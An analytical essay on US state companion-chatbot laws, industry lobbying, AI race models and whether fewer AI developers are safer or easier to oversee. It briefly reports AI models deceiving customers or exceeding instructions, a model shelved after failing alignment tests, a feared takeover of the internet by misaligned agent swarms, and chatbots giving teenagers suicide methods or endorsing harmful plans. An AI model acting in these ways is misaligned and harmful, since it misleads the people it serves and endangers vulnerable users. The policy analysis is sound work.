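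The table compares the Assembly bill of April 2026 with the law Newsom signed in September.

| Provision | April bill | Signed law | Who benefits most from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly, for every operator | Every two years; none before 2032 for operators with revenue under $500 million | Small operators |
| Risk assessments | Yearly | Before a new or substantially modified release | Operators that rarely change their chatbots |
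| Age checks | Required | Optional if the operator treats every user as a child | Operators whose products suit children |
| Memory | Chats deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to longer storage | Long-term memory off by default, with some latitude at 16 and 17 | Products that rely on memory, including ChatGPT |
| Family lawsuits | Any violation that harms a child; punitive damages | Main protections only; no punitive damages | Operators likely to face lawsuits |

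Most of these changes relieve small operators at least as much as large ones. According to the April committee analysis, most of the first round of amendments addressed the trade groups' concerns. These amendments included the option to treat every user as a child. Some pressure for lighter duties came from outside industry. Oakland Privacy, which wanted the bill to cover adults as well as children, also asked for audits every two years instead of every year.

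### Altman and the last week

In April, OpenAI was not listed as a supporter or an opponent of SB 1119. It declared its support in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August and published a statement on 31 August, shortly before the legislature passed the bill. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) backed the bill's audits, age determination and parental controls, and stressed that memory was integral to its product for teenagers. It also wrote that the implementation period would offer chances to "improve key provisions", so it probably expects to keep lobbying.

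That same Friday, legislators amended the bill to narrow the cases in which families could sue AI companies. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety* cites a Politico report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak with Newsom that week to influence the bill. A person familiar with the matter said the two men did not speak directly. OpenAI told Politico that Newsom had talked to a wide range of interested parties.

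The documented facts are therefore an attempted contact, an amendment and a letter of support, all in one week. The link between Altman's attempt and the amendment is an inference from the timing, and Gizmodo called his role, if any, unclear. The denial covers only a direct conversation, but companies also reach governors through staff and lobbyists. Two people briefed on the 2025 negotiations told Lima-Strong that legislators had consulted Newsom's office on the late amendments to SB 243 as well.

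OpenAI had an obvious interest in narrower liability because Adam Raine's parents were suing it. The amendment would do little for OpenAI in that case, which began before SB 1119 existed, but it could limit later lawsuits. Trade groups had complained in April that the bill's penalties were excessive, so the change could have come from them or from OpenAI. The amendment also helps startups, which can least afford to defend a lawsuit.

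### The exclusion for embedded assistants

The strongest evidence of wording that favours particular large companies comes from outside California. *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, compared six state bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law but added limits to it. All except Georgia's excluded chatbots built into another service. This exclusion could exempt Meta's assistant in Instagram or Google's in Gmail, while the law would still cover ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI.

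Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer inferred from the bills' similar wording that someone had coordinated them. An official of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered questions about the company's role.

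Legislators also copy from one another without a company's help. The sponsor of Colorado's bill told The Colorado Sun that it drew on laws in other states, including California. Industry did not agree on every clause. Google supported Hawaii's bill, but the Chamber of Progress complained that the bill's test for when an operator knows a user is a minor could force companies to check ages.

The clause had a different outcome in each state. Gluck and Fryc's bill tracker for the Future of Privacy Forum lists the signings, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports the Arizona veto.

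| State | Exclusion in the March bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Yes | The governor vetoed the bill |
| Colorado | Yes | The House removed the exclusion, and a Senate committee added a narrower one; signed |
| Georgia | No | Signed; Meta and Google are in scope |
| Hawaii | Yes | Signed |
| Idaho | Yes | Signed with an exclusion |
| Nebraska | Yes | The bill stalled, but another chatbot bill became law |

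The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect in July 2027, excludes "a feature within another software application". Nebraska's act probably has a similar exclusion, since Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Idaho's act as closely following it. Georgia has no such exclusion, which puts Meta and Google "squarely in scope", according to Whiteboard Advisors' *state policymakers move to regulate ai chatbots companions*.

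Colorado's legislators revised the clause most closely. The bill that the House amended in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), no longer contained the exclusion. In May a Senate committee adopted a narrower version in the General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*. This version exempts a feature inside another program only if the feature is not designed for companionship, is not itself a conversational AI service and is not part of a social media platform.

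Under that wording, the law would cover Meta's assistant on Instagram, and probably a full chatbot that Google placed inside another product, but not a writing aid in a word processor. The Senate then passed four more amendments before the governor signed the act on 29 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

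Some exclusion of this kind makes sense because the definitions in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska are so broad that the help box in a recipe app might otherwise need a suicide protocol. Small companies that add a chat feature to a fitness or language app also benefit, but companies whose whole product is a chatbot do not.

Even the broad exclusion would save Google little money, because Google needs a crisis protocol and notices for its separate Gemini app anyway, and extending them to Gmail would cost relatively little. Google would gain more by avoiding lawsuits or penalties over the embedded assistant, as well as reminders and content limits that might annoy its users. Someone tired of interruptions in a stand-alone app could switch to the assistant in an app they already use.

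So far, the clearest surviving exclusions are in Idaho and Nebraska, which have about two million people each, while Georgia has more than eleven million. The exclusion also disadvantages the market leader, because ChatGPT is mainly a stand-alone product. It could reduce concentration among chat products while strengthening companies that already dominate email, search or social media.

One phrase in Colorado's act can also affect small and large firms differently. For minors, the act requires "technically feasible" measures against sexual content. The Miami Herald reported that Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, argued that the phrase lets companies decide what they have to do. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that backed the bill, replied that the test is only whether a system is capable of a measure,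 regardless of cost. If courts agree, the phrase will protect children better than Montoya fears, but small operators will not be able to argue that a feasible measure was too expensive.

### What the startup lobby wanted

The American Innovators Network represents startups, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator lead it. Lima-Strong found that the network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital ads about California politics in three months of 2025. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, with warnings that it would "hurt classrooms". The investors who lead the network profit when new companies can enter a market, so they have an interest in low entry costs, but not necessarily in user safety.

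The network's main objection to the 2026 bills, that yearly risk assessments and audits would cost startups disproportionately, was sound. But it said it would support safeguards against suicidal ideation, tools for parents and a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

Large firms' trade groups opposed the same duties. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition, including TechNet and CCIA, which called the audits burdensome and ineffective and the assessments too prescriptive. If the largest companies saw these duties mainly as a way to hold back startups, their trade groups would have had reason to stay quiet. OpenAI broke with the trade groups by endorsing audits, while Google's position is closer to theirs. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes four federal duties to protect minors: interaction guidelines, notices that chatbots are not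 sentient, a ban on gamified rewards and a protocol for self-harm. These do not include audits or age checks.

### Is this regulatory capture?

Self-interest could explain OpenAI's support for SB 1119. On 18 August, ten days before its letter, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens with parental controls and default protections for minors, and its rules for under-18s already banned romantic talk. The law requires competitors to build many of the same protections, which raises their costs. But OpenAI may have built the product because it expected the bill to pass.

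OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had written to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and several companion apps, urging independent audits and child-safety assessments. Supporting a law with similar requirements may have looked better than opposing it. A statute also gives a company a written standard to cite in court, although a family suing the company can cite the same standard.

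Or OpenAI may have agreed with the law. It announced parental controls in September 2025, before any California statute required them, but only after Adam Raine's parents had sued the company.

The audit rule is hard to explain as a plan to burden startups, because smaller operators are exempt until 2032. Until then, it costs OpenAI, Google and Meta money and most startups nothing. OpenAI's letter neither praised nor criticised the exemption. Large companies may still prefer an expensive rule they can tolerate to unpredictable lawsuits.

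Correspondence and draft texts would help most to tell these motives apart, because they could show who proposed the late amendment on lawsuits and the exclusion for embedded assistants. If the wording Google suggested in Hawaii reappeared in other states' bills, the case for coordination would be much stronger. State lobbying reports show how much a company spent but not what wording it requested.

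A company's behaviour when its motives conflict would also help show which one matters most to it. If OpenAI believes in audits, it should support them in states where it faces no ballot fight, and give teenagers the same protections where no law requires them. If it mainly wants a better reputation, its support should fade as the lawsuits and press coverage do. The best test of whether it wants to burden rivals will come shortly before 2032, when legislators may consider extending the exemption for small operators and OpenAI would have to decide whether to oppose the extension.

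## Does less competition make AI companies safer?

Even if the chat laws drive out many small operators, the public could still gain if the remaining companies take more care than the ones that left, or if companies cut fewer corners once they have fewer rivals. Competition can make a company more or less careful, depending largely on whether its customers reward it for being careful or for being fast and permissive.

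### The race to build a powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) makes the best-known argument that fewer rivals would improve large-scale safety. It uses a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

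A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it ε × s × e / µ. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

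s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Once s is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves it. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. A small edge is still as useful as before.

The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A strong team then expects to win without cutting corners, so only weak teams take large risks. Extra rivals make every team less careful at a given level of capability, but they also make a weak winner less likely. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high µ), the improvement in the winner outweighs the loss of care. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

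| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In the bottom row, where skill matters most, the strongest team always wins and takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. The danger still rises with more teams because a narrow lead becomes more likely.

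In Armstrong and colleagues' highly simplified model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the race ends with a single winner. Real AI developers release one system after another and share a market, so economists have since built models in which companies continue to earn money, choose their safety levels repeatedly, or must follow a common rule.

### Rules compared with fewer racers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed while taking only part of the danger into account.

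| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted other inputs to it, so the differences between rows matter more than the levels. By Gan's estimates, less competition lowers the risk about as much as a weak rule on speed and much less than a strong one. Going from three labs to two lowers it by 22 percentage points, a common rule that allows only a year's delay lowers it by slightly more, and one that allows unlimited delay lowers it by 69.

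The figures also depend on how danger adds up across labs. Gan's main version assumes that an extra lab adds no danger by itself if all labs work at the same pace. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs can slow down as more join, but total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

Other remedies do less in Gan's calculations. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the three-lab risk would fall only to about 54%, because the labs would respond by racing faster. If one lab slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down too, but by less. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would leave the race as fast as before.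 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how well voluntary measures work over the long term.

Two competing companies might hold back even if no rule requires it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

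Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a long lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use what they know about rivals only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that speeds up by speeding up too, and that threat works only if they can see what the rival is doing.

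Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, but that they may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that consolidation improves welfare in some settings but not all.

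There is little experimental evidence on how people behave in AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. If companies behave the same way, safety depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals as well as the number of rivals, and a law that widened the gap could lead the trailing companies to take more risks.

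### Why the chat laws barely change the race

The chat laws would remove few, if any, companies from the race to build frontier AI, because the operators most likely to close do not train frontier models. When a small companion app shuts down, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still face the same frontier rivals. The number of competitors in the race models, n, stays the same, so the laws would not produce any safety benefit that comes from a smaller n.

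The exceptions would be developers that depend on income from a chat product, such as MiniMax, which relies heavily on Talkie. If chat laws sharply reduced that income, a challenger would have less to spend on training new models. The effect on the race would still be small unless the challenger was close to the leaders.

The laws could instead make the race slightly fiercer. In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger enough, and the required reduction grows with the commercial prize. With three labs and a prize worth half of everything they have at stake, a lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, while an industry acting together would require only 0.25. If the prize grew to 60% of the total, the racing lab would require about 9.8. A law that steered users to the leading companies would enlarge the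 prize, but only slightly, because users of companion apps that shut down would add little to a market measured in billions of visits.

### When customers reward care

The number of operators matters more for user safety, and economic theory is more favorable to competition among them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that rents its model to several competing firms. When the chatbot misbehaves, the firms lose reputation or face penalties. They can reduce these losses by training the model further, which also wins them customers from their rivals.

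Winning customers from a rival through better safety adds nothing to the industry's total profit, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. One company that owned them all would therefore spend less. But the developer may spend too little, because the operators that rent its model keep part of the benefit, and having fewer operators would not correct that.

Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard raises safety investment whether it applies to the developer or to the firms that use its AI model. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari described, and attributes the difference partly to their leaving out competition among those firms. A strict standard still cuts profits in Tsoy's model and can drive the developer out of the market.

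Tsoy considers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophes. The result also depends on operators losing customers or money when their chatbots fail. If a failure stays private, as a conversation with a lonely teenager often does, the operator loses neither.

The National Health Service (NHS) introduced competition between English hospitals twice, under different rules. In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and little information about quality was available. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, compared areas and years with more and less competition and found that more competition went with shorter waiting times but more deaths after heart attacks. Hospitals apparently cut waiting times because buyers could see them, and neglected aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

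In 2006 the NHS moved to fixed prices and gave patients a choice of five hospitals. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found that patients in areas where hospitals could compete more easily then had shorter stays and were less likely to die, at no greater cost. They estimated a gain of 3,354 life-years (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, 2011).

Research from other countries leans the same way. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 studies. Eight linked competition to better care, one linked it to worse care, and five gave mixed results or found no link. One of the eight examined Germany's publication of hospital performance data in 2008 and found that hospitals in more competitive areas did better on deaths from stroke.

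Most people use chat products for free, so operators compete on quality, as English hospitals did after 2006. But a user can judge whether a chatbot is helpful or pleasant within minutes and may never learn how it handles a suicidal message. In handling such messages, operators are more like the hospitals of the 1990s. If the state published test results or audits that parents could compare, competition might start to improve how chatbots respond to users in crisis too.

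### When customers reward leniency

Some customers want less protection. Drivers want their old cars to pass emissions tests, and the pollution falls mostly on other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price.

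Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. One more rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points from an average of 93%, after allowing for each car's age, mileage and model. At that rate, more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. Garages that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were near. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, which gave ordinary garages a reason to be lenient.

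Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones. The new garages had few customers and could not attract more with low prices. A new companion app is in much the same position when its larger rivals are free, and looser rules are one of the few things it can offer. This is the best evidence for the view that having fewer newcomers would make products safer.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found much larger effects in Chile, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. After the government let an additional testing company into 13 local markets, the overall pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions part alone rose from 90% to 95%, so the stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Fine-particle pollution recorded nearby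 increased by about 20%.

Most of the damage came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors made little difference. Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett's method to Santiago, which already had several companies, and found almost no effect. They conclude that the New York figure is small because many garages there were already lenient.

If chat products follow this pattern, cutting the number of operators from a hundred to ten would not make them strict again, because operators become lenient as soon as they have one competitor. Only a monopoly would remove the pressure to be lenient, and no chat law comes close to creating one. The comparison with garages may fit AI auditors even better, since operators will choose and pay them, and an auditor with many rivals will have reason to please its clients.

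In Chile, the results differed for the two kinds of harm. Stations became just as lenient on brakes and other safety items, but road accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about faults in their own cars and repair them or drive more carefully. An adult who chooses a permissive chatbot may likewise watch for its effects. A 14-year-old in distress is a less reliable judge of those effects, and a stranger whom a user harms with an AI's help had no say in the choice of chatbot.

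### Tests of large and small operators

Having fewer small operators could also make users safer without any company changing its behaviour, if the companies that remained were already safer. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. A researcher posed as a teenager in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots, covering suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

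| Measure | 10 general assistants | 15 companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate reply | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |
| Published a policy on self-harm | 10 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| Published a policy on sexual content | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 |
| Median monthly visits | 152 million | 1.8 million |

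The two groups differ greatly in size and quality, but they also differ in purpose. A companion app aims to stay in character and please the user, which works against interrupting the conversation with a hotline number. Brewster and colleagues did not compare large and small products of the same type, so their results cannot show whether size or design explains the difference in quality. They tested the most visited chatbots and excluded pornographic ones, so their results do not cover the smallest and most permissive apps. They also collected and analysed their data before SB 243 took effect.

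As a rough guide, suppose a companion app closes and half its users in crisis move to general assistants and the other half to similar companion apps. If the test scores held for these users, the share who got an appropriate reply would rise from 22% to about 53%. If they all moved to similar apps, the share would stay at 22%.

A smaller test from August 2025, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, again found that companion bots did worse. Researchers posing as troubled teenagers put six harmful proposals to ten bots, including dropping out of school and dating an older teacher. The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight that presented themselves as therapists endorsed 25%. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". The size of the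 gap is uncertain because the sample included only two companion bots.

Large operators have also failed badly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and got harmful replies from ChatGPT 44% of the time. Those replies included toxic doses of common medicines and a step-by-step suicide plan. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites a test in which both ChatGPT and Claude directly answered questions about which methods of suicide are most lethal.

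On sexual content, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Grok also lacked age checks and text filters just before Australia's rules took effect.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites tests in which newer versions of the leading assistants handled blunt statements of suicidal intent better than older ones did. The tests used the slang and hints typical of teenagers, and most chatbots offered crisis resources. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on how respondents remembered and interpreted their conversations, and it covers large and small products together.

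Size therefore predicts protection only loosely, and the purpose of the product seems to matter more. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers 11 studies and ranks chatbots that clinicians designed for suicide care first, general assistants second, and commercial mental health apps without clinical testing last. In one of those studies, 48% of the commercial apps never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. A small company can build the best or the worst kind of product, so a law that removed operators for being small would remove some of both kinds.

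### Money for restraint and somewhere else to go

A profitable company can afford to hold back a product. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A start-up with three months of cash left would have found it much harder to shelve a model.

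OpenAI did this while Google and Anthropic were taking market share from it, so competition did not prevent restraint. Competition may even have encouraged it, since business customers can switch to a rival if a model deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This one decision does not show whether OpenAI acted mainly for profit, for its reputation or out of concern about the danger.

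Large profits also weaken one reason for companies to be careful, the fear of lawsuits. Public Knowledge argues that an occasional wrongful death suit is a nuisance for OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, but could ruin a small developer. However, a company with $50,000 in the bank cannot pay more than that, whatever harm it does, so a very small operator may take risks that a mid-sized one would avoid. Lawsuits probably put the most pressure on companies that have enough money to lose but not enough to absorb a judgment easily.

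Large companies can also loosen safeguards to please users. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive. On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had new tools for handling mental health problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users. OpenAI also planned to offer erotic conversation to adults behind an age check. Small companion apps already sold this, but so did larger rivals such as xAI, and removing the small apps would not have removed the demand.

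Rivals give unhappy users somewhere to go. ChatGPT's share of active users fell below half in 2026, which shows that people will leave even the leading assistant. That limits how badly its developer can treat them. The traffic figures do not record why people left, and a better model or a lower price may explain more of the change than safety does.

Switching products also works best for people who want more protection and can compare their options. A parent who pays for a family's subscriptions can move to a stricter product, and OpenAI and Google have reason to compete for that parent. A 15-year-old on a free companion app chooses it without a parent, often because it is less strict.

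## Are a few developers easier to oversee than many?

A regulator has a limited number of inspectors, so the more companies it watches, the less time it can give each one. Some people who worry about severe harm from powerful AI conclude that a few developers are easier to keep safe than many, even if those few are no more careful than the rest.

### The case for a short list

The argument is clearest in a field with many developers. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) covers AI models for biological design, which are built by scattered and often non-commercial groups. It warns that rules suited to a few large technology companies would work badly there. Regulators would need more time and money to track compliance, and many countries might have to align their laws to stop developers from exploiting the differences. Consulting all the developers about good practice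 would be slow, whereas the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 began with seven companies. Many of these developers also cannot afford the cybersecurity regulators might want.

Regulators can also inspect each firm more closely when there are fewer of them. One proposal for frontier AI is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says this is workable partly because there are few developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which concerns companies that modify other companies' models, says that as the number of developers grows, regulators have less time for each safety case and there may not be enough qualified experts. Regulators could require safety cases from only some of these companies, but they would then miss some of the risks.

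A recent inspection gives a rough idea of the workload. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, the same study would take one person about a year and a half for three companies and sixteen years for thirty.

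Large developers also have staff who can answer an inspector's questions. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that developers know more than officials about making models safe, and that officials can judge a company's safety practices much more easily than they can devise them. It therefore recommends that developers propose the practices and regulators assess them. A three-person start-up that rents its model may not know how the model was trained, so it has less to tell an inspector.

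Large companies can also pay for more of the harm they cause, whereas a tiny firm with almost nothing to lose has less reason to fear a lawsuit. This is a good argument for preferring large operators when the harm is an injury to one user, but it weakens as the harm grows. Dario Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within a year a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which Amodei runs, could easily pay for that much damage.

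Finally, a small group can more easily reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Three companies form three pairs whose members might distrust each other, while thirty form 435. Amodei proposes that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with independent evaluators inside each company to verify compliance. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is a likely obstacle, because companies that can agree to slow down could also agree on prices.

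Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would cover only a few AI developers. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block unsafe releases, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

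### What a regulator loses with fewer firms

*From Principles to Rules* calls a collaborative relationship with developers vital, but also says that developers need close oversight because others may bear much of the harm they cause. Close cooperation makes inspection productive, but inspectors who rely on a company's explanations may come to share its view of what is reasonable. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks and too slow to press their concerns.

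In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how AI companies might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and 10 influence over academics. Nine mentioned information management, or control over what officials learn, which is the channel that matters most to an inspector. The experts worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided rules. Because the study records expert opinion, it doesn't show how often capture happens.

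Officials may also hesitate to punish a company that the economy depends on. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to serious failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and paid $1.9 billion, but the US Justice Department deferred prosecution. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that the department's leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly out of concern for the financial system. AI companies have had less time to become that important. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI took the service offline there for about four weeks. The same order today would disrupt far more schools and offices.

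In a concentrated market, one company's mistake also reaches more people. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Suppose, for illustration, that any developer's model has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The average number of people affected is the same whether one developer serves everyone or ten developers serve a tenth each. But if faults are independent, the chance that they reach more than half of all users in one year is 5% with one developer and about three in a million with ten.

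Real faults are less independent than that, because developers train on similar data with similar methods. Small operators that rent the same model share its faults, so a hundred companion apps built on three developers' models have at most three independent sources of failure, apart from mistakes the operators add themselves. How much this matters depends on the harm. Bad advice to a thousand teenagers does the same harm whether it comes from one app or ten. But a fault that lets attackers into every hospital at once is much worse than the same number of break-ins spread over years, because when the break-ins are spread out, other hospitals can take the patients.

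Regulators also need several companies to compare. They often judge what a firm could achieve by looking at what similar firms do, and an average over nine firms is about twice as precise as an average over two. Under British law, when large water companies merge, the competition authority considers whether the water regulator will lose a useful comparison. METR made a similar comparison between AI developers in its work at Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. With only Anthropic's data, METR would have had less reason to look for either.

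The objection about private power also concerns market discipline. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, since training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. They expect intense competition among less capable models. Customers who need the most capable models have few alternatives, so developers face less pressure to fix a bad product. Vipra and Korinek therefore want competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers, and they want regulators to set standards for safety, privacy and reliability. If they are right, concentration makes oversight more necessary, which offsets some of the gain from having fewer firms to watch.

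*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists the risks that a licensing system could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that officials could abuse their own powers. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) says that a handful of companies could build very powerful AI around a narrow set of moral views. It notes that a small team controlled GPT-3 when OpenAI had about 150 employees.

The companies on the short list would also have a large say in designing the oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. The proposal may be sincere, but an industry-wide slowdown also hurts the leader less than its challengers.

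### Evidence from banking

Banking is the closest comparison that has been measured. Public supervisors have inspected banks for generations, a bank's failure can hurt people who never used it, and countries differ widely in how much a few banks dominate the industry. Amodei also cites banking because some supervisors work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee.

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine published the best-known cross-country test in 2006. They used data on about 70 countries from 1980 to 1997 and measured concentration by the three largest banks' share of all bank assets. After controlling for economic conditions, shocks and bank regulation, they found that systemic crises were less likely where banking was more concentrated.

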